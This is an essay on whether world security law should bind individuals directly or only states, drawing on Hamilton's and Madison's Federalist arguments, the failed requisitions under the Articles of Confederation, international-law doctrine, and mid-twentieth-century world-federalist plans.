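# Whether world security law should bind individuals directly or only states

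## What it means for a law to bind a state or a person

World security law means rules for the whole world that forbid war, or that forbid making and holding certain weapons or dangerous technologies. Only parts of such law exist. The United Nations Charter forbids member governments to attack one another, and separate treaties ban chemical and biological weapons for the states that have joined them. Ranney (2012), in *World Peace Through Law*, traces plans for a fuller system to the British philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose 1789 plan called for smaller armed forces and a common court that would settle disputes between nations but have no power to coerce. The world federalists, whose movement was most popular just after the Second World War, went further and wanted a global legislature with its own courts and police, and law that those courts could enforce on individuals.

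Bentham's court would have judged nations, while the federalists' courts would have tried individuals. The debate over which of the two a world security law should address is old. Alexander Hamilton, writing as Publius in *The Federalist 15* (1787), one of a series of newspaper essays in favour of the new American constitution, had already argued that a law binding only governments can be enforced only by war. Much of the disagreement since then is real, but some of it arises because "bind" has several meanings.

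### Four questions

About any law one can ask:

1. Whom does it command? That party is the law's addressee.
2. Who suffers when someone breaks it? The liable party is whoever goes to prison, pays the fine or loses the trade.
3. Whom or what do inspectors watch?
4. Who does the enforcing?

Within one country, people rarely ask separately whom a law commands, whom it punishes, and who detects and arrests violators, because the answers are usually closely related. A law against burglary commands and punishes individuals, and the police both look for burglars and arrest them. The answers sometimes differ, as when a parking rule commands the driver but the city fines the car's owner.

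The answers differ much more under treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Under its Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, each member state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, and must back the prohibition with penal law that also covers its nationals abroad. The treaty is therefore addressed to states, but a chemist who breaks the resulting national law can go to prison. According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a summary from India's national authority for the treaty, plants that produce the listed chemicals are subject to their own government's reporting rules and to inspection by the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has no police, so the chemist would be arrested by his own government's.

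A law that binds states can be made to bind persons with very little redrafting. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the commission setting up the OPCW wrote a model statute for member states to copy. The statute, as the OPCW quotes it, puts "No person shall" in front of part of the treaty's ban, repeated almost word for word, and so applies the same prohibitions to persons.

A rule addressed to a state can also end up hurting a person. *What Is International Law?*, the opening chapter of a 2003 American casebook, describes how the United States took two Border Patrol agents off field duty because they had followed two suspects into Mexico and so "breached Mexico's sovereignty". Mexico's right was against the United States, but the United States punished the two agents, its own employees. In a similar case, Canadian police arrested someone 200 yards inside the United States.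 Washington protested and demanded to know what Canada was doing about the officer. Canada released the prisoner and then requested him through the extradition treaty. The governments handled both incidents without a world court or an army.

Readers of proposals for world law should keep the four questions apart, because people can mean very different things by "binding individuals". An advocate may mean only that a guilty minister should stand trial so that nobody has to bomb his country. An opponent may take it to mean that inspectors will enter private homes. The advocate is describing punishment and the opponent monitoring, and a law could easily provide for either without the other.

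### The default in international law

International lawyers call a party that holds rights and duties directly under international law a "subject" of it. Lassa Oppenheim's *International Law. A Treatise* (1912) gives the classic view that the subjects are states, "solely and exclusively". On this view, not even a king or an ambassador is a subject. When the law of nations appears to give an ambassador privileges, it actually obliges the host country to grant them through its own national law. Duties work the same way. A neutral country's nationals must observe certain rules in wartime because their own government, which owes this to other states, has imposed those rules on them. Oppenheim lists in a footnote colleagues who still denied that only states are subjects.

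Oppenheim based this view on consent. He held that law of any kind rests on the common consent of a community's members, and that the members of the international community are states. They make its rules by signing treaties, or by behaving over a long period as if a rule were binding. The result is a law between states, with no authority above them. Oppenheim wrote that a national judge must therefore apply national law when it conflicts with the law of nations, and cannot apply an international rule that the country has never adopted. By default, then, a prosecutor could not use a treaty against hoarding plutonium to charge a private hoarder until the legislature had passed a statute. Some constitutions soften this. The American one makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, although lawyers there still argue over which treaties need a statute before courts can apply them.

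A plainer reason why treaties usually address states is that states have the police and the prisons. The international system has no central executive that can coerce anyone, as *What Is International Law?* concedes, and the normal sanction for a breach is retaliation by the injured state. The same chapter still claims that states regularly comply with almost all the rules and settle most disputes by negotiation. That is probably true, and it matters. But most of those rules cover subjects such as borders, diplomats and trade, where each side wants the other to go on complying next year. A high average rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a government that wants a secret bomb will comply.

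Oppenheim's "exclusively" was too strong even for his own century. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the period between the wars, gave its opinion in the *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig Case (the Beamtenabkommen)*. Danzig railwaymen had passed into the service of the Polish railways under an agreement that set their terms of employment, and Poland contended that the agreement created rights only between the two governments. The court accepted the general principle that a treaty cannot, as such, create direct rights and obligations for private individuals. It then rejected Poland's contention, because the parties to a treaty may intend exactly that. So the default is only a default. States that want a treaty to reach persons directly can write one that does. (The railwaymen were claiming benefits, of course. A rule that sends people to prison asks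 more of the governments that sign it.)

Individuals have since gained acceptance in international law, a process that Giorgetti (2019), in *Rethinking the Individual in International Law*, describes as "gradual and asymmetrical". They now count as subjects in human rights law and international criminal law. In most other fields they have formal rights but cannot bring claims themselves and must rely on their state of nationality. Textbook definitions of international law have shifted accordingly. J. L. Brierly's definition, in a 1963 edition, covers only states and their relations with one another, while the American Law Institute's 1987 definition adds international organisations and "some of their relations with persons". Scholars still disagree about what this change means for the individual's status. Salako, in *The Individual in International Law*, contrasts the traditional doctrine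 that the individual is a mere object of the law with a newer one that the individual was a subject from the start, and calls the matter uncertain. This dispute matters less for a world security law than it seems to, because both sides can agree that if a treaty does not mention persons, each government is left to deal with them.

### Leagues, confederations, federations and unitary governments

The same four questions distinguish the kinds of union states can form. The loosest is a league, or just a treaty. Hamilton, famous for attacking weak unions, saw "nothing absurd or impracticable" in a league of independent nations, as long as the treaty sets out its purposes and all the details in advance and the parties understand that carrying it out depends on their good faith.

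A confederation adds a standing common body that can go on making decisions after the treaty is signed. Oppenheim defines it as a union whose organs have power over the member states but none over their citizens. The American states formed one before 1787, Switzerland was one until 1848 and Germany was one from 1815 to 1866. The American Congress could decide, with no legal limit, how many men and how much money it needed, but it could not recruit or tax citizens itself and had to ask the states for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) also lists a member's right to leave, vetoes on many issues, and a centre with no tax base or voters of its own among the usual features of a confederation.

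In a federation, the common government and the governments of the member states both act on citizens directly, so each citizen must obey two authorities. Neither level of government can change the division of powers alone. A unitary state has one final authority, and its central legislature can take back the powers held by local councils or provinces.

| | Whom it commands | Who is liable | Whom or what it watches | Who enforces |
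|---|---|---|---|---|
| League or treaty | Member governments | Member governments | Whatever the treaty opens to inspection, sometimes nothing | The other members, each for itself |
| Confederation | Member governments | Member governments | Mainly whether members deliver what the common body asked for | The members jointly, in the last resort by force |
| Federation | Persons, and member states on some matters | Persons, and member states in some lawsuits | Persons and premises, within the subjects the constitution lists | The federation's own courts and officers |
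| Unitary state | Persons and local authorities | Persons and local authorities | Anything national law reaches | The state's own courts and officers |

The column on watching is the least definite of the four. The classic definitions don't include watching, and a league is still a league if its members agree to very intrusive inspection.

Modern readers may misread old texts on this subject, because in the 1780s "federal" meant roughly what "confederal" means now, and a government that acted on individuals was "national". James Madison uses the words in that older sense in *The Federalist 39* (1788), where he answers critics who said that the new constitution had abolished the federal form. He applies five tests to the constitution: who ratifies it, where its officers get their power, on whom that power operates, how far it extends, and who can amend it. The results are mixed. For example,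 the government's powers are national in their operation because they fall on individual citizens, but federal in their extent because they cover only listed subjects and leave everything else to the states.

Madison treats the operation of a government's powers and their extent as separate tests, so a world authority could put individuals on trial without being a world government in the full sense, with a say in schools and taxes. It could have power over every person on earth in matters of plutonium and no power in any other matter. Whether it would stay within that limit is a fair but separate concern.

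Madison also conceded that even under the new constitution, states would sometimes appear in court as states, and the government would then have to proceed against them "in their collective and political capacities only". He called this a blemish and thought it "perhaps unavoidable in any plan". The best-known union that governs persons was thus a mixture from the beginning. The European Union is a different sort of mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many scholars would class it as a confederation, though it has several elements typical of a federation.

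### Three cases

An imaginary world law will serve as a test for the arguments that follow. It forbids anyone to hold more than a small amount of plutonium outside inspected sites. Plutonium is a metal that forms in nuclear reactors. A few kilograms, which could fit in the boot of a car, are enough for a bomb. Someone breaks the law in one of three ways.

- Case A: a government orders its own scientists to build up a secret stock.
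- Case B: a private maker builds up the stock, and the government knows but refuses to stop him, try him or hand him over. Such a refusal is called shielding.
- Case C: a private maker hides the stock from a government that would arrest him tomorrow if it knew.

Existing law already treats these cases differently in deciding whether the state is to blame. Under the standard code, the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state can do wrong by omission as well as by action. Case A is simple because the minister's order is the country's breach. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the code, explains that under Article 4 the conduct of any organ of the state is the conduct of the state.

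In case B the maker's conduct is his own, since private acts do not normally count as acts of the state. They do if the state "acknowledges and adopts" them, in the words of Article 11 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles* (2001). According to a United Nations record of the Commission's debates, a state that has not adopted a private act can still be responsible if its organs ought to have prevented or punished the act and failed to. The same passage treats an official who acts in a private capacity as a private person, so a general who steals plutonium to sell it belongs in case C.

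Case C is the difficult one for a law that commands only states. A government that took reasonable care and had no way of knowing about the plutonium has arguably broken no rule. The drafters could close this gap by making each state answer for the result, whatever care it took, but they would then penalise a government that shared their aim. A law that commands persons has no such gap, because someone has violated it in all three cases. In A the violators are the minister and his scientists, and in B and C the violator is the maker. Identifying a violator is still far from arresting one, however, and in case A the local police take their orders from the violator.

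The right addressee, the right target for inspection and the right enforcer may therefore differ from case to case. This makes the law hard to draft, because legislators must write it before anyone knows which case will arise. An inspector who finds a few kilograms of nuclear material unaccounted for at a reactor cannot tell at first whether a minister, a businessman with friends in the ministry or a thief has it.

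## Hamilton's argument that law on governments ends in war

Suppose the nuclear material missing from the reactor turns up in a ministry vault, which means the government itself has broken the law. A world court orders the government to hand it over, and the government refuses. Hamilton held that an authority facing such a refusal can only go to war or drop the matter, and that the way to avoid that choice is to write laws that bind individuals from the start.

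Under the Articles of Confederation, the thirteen states' 1781 agreement of union, Congress asked the states for funds and soldiers and often got too little of either. The new constitution would let Congress tax people directly. Hamilton defended this change in *The Federalist 15* and *16*, but he argued in general terms about any authority set over governments, so later advocates of world law could reuse almost all of his argument.

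### The argument in steps

Hamilton, writing as Publius, packed most of the reasoning into a few paragraphs of No. 15. Taken apart, it goes like this:

1. A law needs a penalty for disobedience. A command without one is only advice.
2. An authority can inflict a penalty in two ways: through courts and their officers, which Hamilton called the coercion of the magistracy, or through military force, the coercion of arms.
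3. Courts and officers can act only on persons. A court can pass sentence on a state, but only an army can carry the sentence out.
4. So when a state breaks a law that binds only states, the common authority must use armed force or let the breach go unpunished.
5. States will break such laws often.
6. A union that fights its members over every breach lives in civil war, and a union that lets the breaches go has no laws, only recommendations.
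7. A union that means to govern must therefore make laws for persons.

The fourth step follows from the first three, but Hamilton overstated it when he wrote that "every breach of the laws must involve a state of war". An authority can always decline to fight, as it did in the American case.

The first step of Hamilton's argument requires only that a penalty matters when a member has a strong reason to disobey, as a government that wants a bomb does. He can therefore concede that people keep many rules that carry no penalty. His claim that courts can reach only persons is more open to objection, and modern scholars have attacked it more than any other part of the argument.

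Hamilton put the most effort into showing that states will disobey. Supporters of the old system had expected a sense of common interest to keep the states faithful. He replied that groups behave worse than individuals. Concern for reputation restrains a person less when the disgrace of a bad act "is to be divided among a number", and factions push assemblies into things their members would be ashamed to do alone. A minister who votes with twenty colleagues to keep the plutonium can tell himself that the decision was not really his. Hamilton offered no evidence that groups behave worse beyond the agreement of "all accurate observers", and groups do sometimes restrain a reckless member. But a cabinet vote does make it harder to say who is to blame for a decision.

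Hamilton also thought that people who hold sovereign power resent outside attempts to direct it, so the members of a union will always tend to pull away from the centre.

Another of his reasons applies even when governments are honest. If a common measure needs the help of each member government, each will decide for itself whether the measure is wise, with its own interests in view and without the information that the common council had. In the American case, thirteen legislatures, sitting far apart and at different times, all had to reach the same conclusion, and even honest ones would often have failed to. A United Nations measure that needed every member's help would require the same agreement among 193 governments.

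Hamilton argued that disobedience also spreads. When some states paid less than their share, the others asked why they should pay more than theirs. He admitted that even far-sighted men found this hard to answer. One by one, he wrote, the states had withdrawn their support, though none had decided to end the union.

This argument applies to a common body that keeps issuing new orders. Hamilton thought a plain league was workable, but he didn't expect much from one either. Early in the eighteenth century, the European powers had made triple and quadruple alliances to keep the peace, and had broken them almost as soon as they made them.

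### Doing nothing and resisting openly

An obvious objection to Hamilton's argument is that a state can also obstruct a law on individuals if it dislikes that law. It can protect its citizens from the common authority's officers, and the authority must then fight or give up, just as it must when a state defies a law on governments. If this is right, it makes no difference whether the law binds individuals or states.

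Hamilton raised this objection himself in *The Federalist 16*, and his answer matters more to the argument than anything in No. 15. He distinguished "mere non compliance" from "direct and active resistance". When a common measure needs a state legislature to act, the legislature can defeat it by doing nothing or by passing something evasive. This neglect is easy to disguise and alarms nobody. The state's leaders may even take credit for it by pointing to some temporary advantage they have won for their people. A law that applies directly to citizens stays in force even if the legislature does nothing. To stop it, the state's leaders have to obstruct it publicly through a clear abuse of power.

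They also need accomplices beyond a majority in the legislature, because judges who have not joined the plot will declare the legislature's act void, and the people may take the union's side. Hamilton expected such attempts to be rare because they would endanger those who made them.

In the plutonium example, if the world law requires each government to ban private stocks and inspect for them, a reluctant government can leave the bill in committee for years, or pass it and hire only two inspectors. If the law instead binds individuals, and the world authority has its own court and officers, the same government would have to order its police to turn the officers back at the factory gate. It may well do so, but someone has to give that order, someone has to carry it out, and everyone can see what has happened.

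This advantage is largest where disobedience is an omission, such as not paying taxes or shielding a private maker, which a government can do just by failing to arrest him. It is smaller in case A, where the government is building up the secret stock itself. That requires giving orders and moving material, so the government can't break the law by doing nothing, whether the law binds states or persons. A law on persons still helps there by giving the scientists a reason to refuse or to talk, but Hamilton's contrast between idleness and open resistance doesn't explain this benefit.

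Hamilton also argued in No. 16 that when a state failed to pay, Congress could seldom tell whether it was unwilling or unable. The state could always plead inability, so only a flagrant case would justify force. He feared that a majority in the common council would then judge such cases by faction and punish the states it disliked. A weapons law has the same problem when a private stock is discovered, because a government that shielded the maker can always claim it did not know.

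Hamilton accepted that war could still break out under laws that bind individuals. He thought ordinary police and magistrates could deal with unruly individuals, and a union could put down a local rising with more resources than any single state had. But he thought "mortal feuds" that spread through a whole nation or most of it usually end in revolution or the break-up of the country, and that no form of government can always prevent or control them. He therefore saw no point in blaming a constitution for failing to do so.

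That is fair, but it greatly narrows his conclusion, which becomes that law on persons avoids war unless a whole people, or most of one, is prepared to fight. American states did later resist openly, in the disputes over nullification and secession. A world authority would also be dealing with members that already have armies and national loyalties, which makes it much easier to imagine a whole people fighting an outside authority.

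### What happened to the requisitions

Hamilton's evidence came mostly from requisitions, Congress's requests to the states. Each state government could meet its share however it wished, according to Besharov's (2001) review of Keith Dougherty's book *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation*. In *Coercive Powers Amendment*, an article on the attempts to give Congress more power, Ruppert (2015) explains that Article VIII divided expenses by the value of land in each state and left the state legislatures to levy the taxes, and that Article XIII required every state to abide by the decisions of Congress but provided no way to enforce them. George Washington complained in 1780 that one state would comply, another would neglect to, and another would do half.

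In February 1781 Congress tried to get an income of its own by asking the states to let it levy a five percent duty on imports. Ruppert reports that only Rhode Island opposed the plan, but one refusal was enough to block it. The request failed in December 1782, according to CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), and within weeks Hamilton and Madison were on a committee that proposed another five percent duty. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, records one more rejection in 1785.

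That year Congress asked the states for $3 million, four times the previous year's amount. According to a Macmillan textbook, 30 percent was for running the government, 30 percent for foreign lenders and 40 percent for Americans who held government bonds. New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the demand. Neither had a major port to bring in import duties, and both were already pressing their farmers to pay off state debts. Hamilton said that when a state did not pay, as here, Congress could rarely tell whether it was unable or unwilling.

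In 1786 Congress considered collecting taxes itself. It also considered charging states that were late with their quotas a fee of ten percent a year, but a state that had refused to pay its quota could refuse to pay the fee as well.

Hamilton gave his own tally of the states' payments to the New York convention that met in June 1788 to vote on the constitution. *The Debates in the Convention of the State of New York* records him calling New Hampshire and North Carolina "totally delinquent" and saying that many other states had paid a very small part. He said only Pennsylvania and New York had fully done their duty. He was trying to win New Yorkers' votes, so there is some reason to doubt his praise of their state. His tally also fits badly with his claim in No. 15 that each state in turn had followed the others in withdrawing its support. If two of the thirteen kept paying in full, the bad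 example swayed most states but not all.

His opponents had other explanations. John Lansing blamed the country's distress on the cost of the war and a burst of postwar spending on European goods. Melancton Smith thought that important men had ruined public confidence in the old system by disparaging it across the continent. Hamilton replied that New York had suffered as much from the war as any state and had still paid.

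Modern research mostly supports him on this point. In *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, Cain and Dougherty (1999) study the system at the time of an uprising in Massachusetts in 1786 and 1787. They find that the states had enough resources to fund a national army but frequently failed to pay. Inability therefore can't fully explain the missed payments.

Economists describe the rest as a problem of public goods, things such as defence that benefit everyone whether or not they have paid. Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal Cost Sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, use this kind of analysis to show why rational states would not share costs as the Articles intended. Suppose, as a made-up example, that thirteen equal states pay into a common army, and each dollar produces two dollars' worth of safety, spread evenly. A state that pays one dollar gets back 2/13 of a dollar, or about 15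 cents, so it does better to keep the dollar whatever the others do. If all thirteen reason this way, nobody pays, although if all had paid, each would have made a net gain of one dollar for every dollar it put in.

No state in this example needs to be proud, shameless or fond of power, so the conclusion that states will underpay holds even if Hamilton was wrong about the psychology of assemblies. The model leaves out his point about copying, since its states withhold payment regardless of what their neighbours do. But copying mattered to people at the time. Dougherty opens a chapter with a remark by Edmund Randolph of Virginia that every state used the probable delinquency of the others as its pretext for not paying.

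*An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) tests the two sides' explanations against records of troop requisitions. The Federalist explanation is that state politicians contributed when the army was protecting their own state's interests. The Anti-Federalist explanation is that they contributed to meet the union's needs, out of a sense of duty to it. The records fit the Federalist explanation better, though they come from wartime, when Hamilton thought that common danger had held the bad effects of law on governments in check. If anything, that makes them a generous test of the states' sense of duty.

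Some writers accept Hamilton's facts but reject his conclusion. *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation? It Just Ain't So!*, an article in *Economic Affairs*, treats Congress's difficulty in raising money as a benefit. People who fear a world authority more than its absence could likewise see each government's power to ignore an order under a security law as a safeguard. This position is coherent, but it gives up on binding the governments that most need to be bound.

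The American record has a more serious limit as evidence, because Congress never sent an army to collect a requisition. The record therefore supports Hamilton's claim that commands without a penalty become recommendations, but it does not test his claim that penalising a state means war. For the second claim, he had to rely on reasoning and foreign history.

### Sending an army into a state

Several American politicians had wanted to use force against the states. Ruppert recounts that in October 1780 the New York Assembly proposed that whenever a state failed to meet its quota, Congress should order the commander in chief to march into it and "by a Military Force, compel it to furnish its Deficiency". A convention of northern states at Hartford endorsed the idea, but only for 1780 and 1781. The minister and congressman John Witherspoon wrote that he would never support it.

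Madison then favored force, and in March 1781 he and two colleagues drafted an amendment that would have let Congress compel delinquent states "by sea as well as by land". It would also have let Congress seize the ships and goods of such a state or any of its citizens, and cut off the state's trade. Madison assured Thomas Jefferson that two or three armed vessels stationed against a state's trade would make most states pay promptly. A larger committee reduced the plan to a power to impose short wartime embargoes and a rule earmarking state taxes for Congress, but that version failed.

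Madison's plan deserves more attention than it gets under Hamilton's two categories. A blockade is coercion of arms, but a couple of ships off a harbour are a long way from a civil war. Hamilton's answer, in a 1782 essay that Ruppert quotes, was that the small operation would grow. The contest would seldom be between the common authority and one disobedient member, and would instead set one group of members against another.

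Federalist No. 16 explains why law on governments ends in war. Several states usually fail to meet their obligations at once, and their shared position gives them a reason to unite. A large state can win over its neighbours by claiming that everyone's liberty is under threat. If it finds no allies within the union, it can seek them among foreign powers, which are glad to see a rival union quarrel. Once fighting starts, wounded pride can drive the states to extremes. Hamilton thought the first such war would probably dissolve the union, and called this its violent death. He believed a "more natural death" was already under way, as obedient states copied the disobedient ones instead of fighting them.

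A week later, in *The Federalist 20*, Madison and Hamilton (1787) discussed the Dutch republic, a union of seven provinces whose common assembly also raised money by quotas. They wrote that the union had more than once collected unpaid quotas at the point of the bayonet. They called this "practicable, though dreadful" in a union where one member, the province of Holland, was stronger than all the others combined and several were too small to resist. They thought it would be "utterly impracticable" among members of roughly equal strength.

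A world security law that relies on armed force is likely to bind only weak states, because collective force might work against a small country but would be hopeless against a nuclear power. Hamilton had noticed the same pattern in older confederacies, which had rarely tried force except against their weaker members.

Madison reached much the same conclusion as Hamilton in No. 20. He called "a sovereignty over sovereigns" a "solecism", a contradiction in terms, and said that in practice it replaces law with violence. He claimed that experience proved this unequivocally, but the evidence was less clear. Smith pointed out in New York that the Dutch union, for all its defects, still existed and had enjoyed as much internal peace and prosperity as almost any country. He granted that the confederated republics of antiquity had all fallen, but added that the unconfederated ones had too. Hamilton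 answered that only the pressure of hostile neighbours had kept the Dutch together. If he was right, neighbours can hold a union together despite a bad constitution, but a union of the whole world would have no neighbours.

By the time he wrote this, Madison had changed his mind about force. The plan that Virginia's delegates brought to the constitutional convention in May 1787 contained a clause allowing the union to use its whole force against a delinquent state. Madison opposed the clause on 31 May, saying that the use of force against a state "would look more like a declaration of war ...". The delegates set it aside. In June they rejected a rival plan from New Jersey that contained a similar power. Decades later, President James Buchanan used Madison's sentence to argue that Congress could not coerce a state that was leaving the union (reproduced on the history blog elektratig, 2007).

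Madison's notes of the debates show that he doubted both the justice and the usefulness of such force when applied to people collectively. George Mason of Virginia had made the point a day earlier, arguing that a government acting directly on individuals could limit punishment to those whose guilt required it. In June he returned to it more heatedly. He said that even despots had not yet punished unpaid taxes with death, and that doing so would be merciful compared with sending soldiers to collect the revenue, because soldiers using bayonets could not separate the innocent from the guilty.

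This argument from fairness is separate from Hamilton's seven steps and would hold even if armies were cheap and always won. A farmer who has paid his taxes does not deserve to be invaded because his legislature kept the money. A merchant whose ship Congress seized under Madison's own plan of 1781 would have had the same complaint. The argument also applies to milder penalties on states, because the people who pay the fine or lose the trade are seldom the ministers who gave the order. It addresses only who should be liable, not whom inspectors should watch.

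The famous line that "to coerce the states is one of the maddest projects that was ever devised" seems to come from Hamilton's speech to the New York convention on 20 June 1788, though people often credit it to *The Federalist*. He introduced it with "It has been observed", so he may have been repeating someone else. No earlier speaker in the printed debates uses the phrase. His ally Robert R. Livingston had warned about military force the day before, but the reporter only summarised that part of the speech, and the phrase could have been lost there. Hamilton went on to say that no state would ever let itself be used to coerce another, so Congress would need a standing army to enforce its requisitions or have to live with an empty treasury.

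The framers kept some role for force. The Constitution lets Congress call out the militia "to execute the Laws of the Union", which ordinarily means acting against the people who resist those laws rather than against their state as a whole.

### Federal officers in every home

Opponents of the constitution, whom historians call Anti-Federalists, mostly conceded that requisitions had failed. Lansing even accepted that the union might have to deal with individuals. He proposed that Congress keep asking the states first and legislate for individuals only where a state had not complied, so federal tax collectors would not operate in states that complied.

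Livingston thought Lansing's plan the worst of both systems. Congress would have to appoint the revenue officers in advance. If the states paid, it would be keeping an expensive service with nothing to do. If a state refused, federal officers would start work there "in direct opposition to the declared sense of the legislature". This second objection is a good one. The officers would arrive only after the state government had publicly opposed them, so every use of the power would begin as a confrontation. Under the new constitution they would be there every day, collecting ordinary duties from people who were not in dispute with anyone. The expense of idle officers seems a weaker objection, since people pay for fire brigades and hope not to need them.

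Other Anti-Federalists also worried about that daily presence. In his sixth essay, of 27 December 1787, a New York writer using the pen name Brutus, whose identity remains uncertain, warned that the federal power to tax would enter every gentleman's house, watch over his cellar, wait on the cook in the kitchen and follow the master to his bedroom. He was exaggerating, but a government that taxes wine has to find out how much is in each cellar, while one that asks a state for a lump sum does not.

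Hamilton had answered a more general form of the worry three weeks earlier, in *Federalist No. 17* (available on the website The Great Thinkers). Some feared that a union with power over individuals would take over the powers left to the states. Hamilton argued that it would have no motive to, because it would already control commerce, finance, negotiation and war, which were all that attracted ambitious people. He thought nobody hungry for power would want to supervise farming or settle disputes between neighbours. If federal politicians did want such things, voters in the states would stop them.

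Hamilton's reply does not answer Brutus's complaint. Hamilton was arguing about which subjects the union would take over, while Brutus was concerned with how closely it would have to look at people within a subject it had from the start. A union can leave farming alone and still send an official to count the barrels. The reply is even weaker for a security authority, whose whole business would be war, the most tempting item on Hamilton's list. Its officials would have plenty of attractive powers to stretch.

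Hamilton also reassured his readers that states could encroach on the union far more easily than the union could on the states, because state governments, if they were upright and prudent, would generally have more influence over the people. This is probably even truer of nations today than of American states then. But it weakens his argument in No. 16, where he relied on the people to support the union if a state government tried to block its laws. The more his readers trusted their own state, the less they had to fear from federal officers, but the less likely they were to side with those officers in a confrontation.

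Hamilton could hope for both in America, where he expected people to be attached to the union as well as to their states. Livingston had told the New York convention that such a union was possible only in America. Wise men had long dreamed of a union of nations, he said, but every attempt in Europe would fail because princes would never give an umpire enough power to enforce his decisions. Americans, he argued, shared a language and a religion. More important, they believed that the power of both levels of government belonged to the people, so they cared little which level held it. A world security law would have to work without a common language or religion, and in many countries without the belief that power belongs to the people.

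## How the world-law plans made individuals liable

Livingston thought that a union of nations could work only in America, but Streit (1939), in *Union Now*, proposed a federal republic of fifteen democracies, among them the United States, Britain and France. Streit was an American journalist who had covered the League of Nations from Geneva since 1929. The members of his republic would share a citizenship, a defence force, a market without customs duties, a currency and a postal system, and each would run its other affairs as before. He chose them with some of Livingston's caution, picking countries that already had a good deal in common. For practical purposes they spoke two languages, English and French, and none had fought another for over a century. Other nations could join as they became democracies, until the republic covered the earth.

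### One lawbreaker against 300 million

Streit classed every organisation of states as either a league, whose law binds governments, or a union, whose law binds persons. He quoted Hamilton on the two kinds of coercion and then tried to quantify the difference.

If one country in a league of fifteen democracies with 20 million people each defies the league, the other fourteen have 280 million people, so the odds against it are 14 to 1. If one person defies a union of the same fifteen countries, the odds are 299,999,999 to 1.

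The larger figure holds only if nobody helps the lawbreaker, which may be true of a burglar. But a minister who orders a secret stock of plutonium has a ministry and a police force behind him, and perhaps most of the voters. If all 20 million back him, the odds are 14 to 1 again, whoever the law makes liable. So the comparison is useful only if making one man liable reduces his support.

Madison and Mason had objected to collective punishment because it was unjust. Streit argued that the injustice also strengthens the lawbreaker. If 12 million of a state's 20 million voters elect a government that breaks its obligations to a league, the league's blockade hurts the 8 million who voted against that government just as much, which pushes them towards resisting too. A union that arrests only the guilty gives nobody else a reason to resist.

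Streit's main evidence was the League's attempt to stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. He reported that the League's verdict united Italians behind their government, and that Switzerland and Austria kept Italy's routes to Germany open. When the League began to consider an oil embargo, Italy turned to poison gas in the hope of winning before the embargo took effect. He concluded that slow sanctions give an aggressor a reason to hurry. The episode is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the League never imposed the oil embargo, and Britain and France left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. It shows the effect of half-hearted sanctions, and determined ones may have a different effect. But Streit also explained why the sanctions were half-hearted. The members who must enforce a league's sanctions lose trade and risk war themselves, and the offender's neighbours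 risk the most.

He also argued that a league can't stop a crime before it happens. A policeman can arrest a man who is creeping up on someone with a knife, but a league can't arrest a nation on suspicion. Italy prepared its invasion openly for nine months, and the League could do little except try to reconcile Italy and Ethiopia. Its members would not risk war until their voters felt outraged, which would not happen until Italy attacked. A state accused of aggression could also help decide what to do about another state. On 10 April 1936 the British and French foreign ministers spent the morning debating what to do about Italy, and the afternoon debating with Italy what to do about Germany.

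The policeman in this example has to be close enough to see the knife, so early arrest depends on somebody watching people. Streit hardly discussed this. He was thinking of ordinary policing and supposed that one policeman for every thousand potential lawbreakers would be enough, but plutonium in a locked cellar is harder to detect than a man with a knife.

He admitted that a member state might defy the union as a state. If it rejected a ruling of the union's supreme court, the union would face "a league's problem". He expected this to be rare. The members would have handed over foreign trade and the power to make war, and so would have lost their usual reasons for fighting and the means to fight. Their citizens would also be citizens of the union, and would tend to arbitrate disputes between state and union. The union could also charge a rebellious governor and his colleagues with treason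 without involving their people.

The loss of the means to fight probably matters most here. A governor charged with treason can fight if he has an army, but without one he is in much the same position as any other suspect. Hamilton had written for states that kept their militias, so Streit was adding disarmament to Hamilton's argument, although he presented it as a consequence of union and credited the result to the change from states to persons.

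He refused to count the American Civil War against his theory because he said it tested whether the union could survive, not whether it could enforce its laws. For a security law there is little difference between the two, because a country that expels the inspectors has in effect seceded from the law.

His union also would not have governed the countries he feared most, Germany, Italy and Japan. It would have deterred them with its armed and economic strength until, he hoped, their own people overthrew the dictators. Its law would have applied to individuals inside the union, but beyond its borders armed states would still have confronted one another.

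### Plans for the atomic age

Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publisher, extended the argument to the whole world in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945). Ayusawa calls the book a classic in *World Peace Through World Law*, a Japanese survey of peace plans. Reves held that groups of people fight when each has sovereign power and no law stands above them, and that they stop when they hand that power to a larger unit. He thought treaties could not stop the fighting because they leave each group sovereign. He wanted a law above nations that would apply to individuals, and he saw the new United Nations as one more league of sovereign states.

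Hamilton said that law imposed on governments leads to war. Reves went further and made the lack of a common sovereign the cause of war in general. But people who share a sovereign also fight, as Spaniards did in the civil war that ended six years before Reves's book came out. He gave principles rather than a draft constitution, so his answers to the four questions are partial. The law would command and punish individuals, but he left inspectors and police to whoever would write the constitution.

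The columnist Walter Lippmann came closer to Hamilton's reasoning in his essay for *One World or None* (1946), a collection written mostly by atomic scientists. He wanted international agreements on atomic weapons to apply to individuals rather than sovereign states. Under collective security, the system in which all members act together against an aggressor, peaceful countries must be ready to fight a total war. Lippmann thought this frightened the countries enforcing the law as much as those breaking it, so governments would not use collective security for anything less than their own survival.

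This is Hamilton's dilemma between fighting and letting the breach go, with higher stakes. But Lippmann's argument needs fewer premises. It doesn't depend on whether assemblies behave worse than individuals or whether the American states could have paid their requisitions. It requires only that war has become too terrible to use as a penalty. It therefore withstands the historical objections better than Hamilton's, but it has the same gap. It explains why punishing a nuclear power is hopeless, but arresting that power's president may be hopeless for the same reason.

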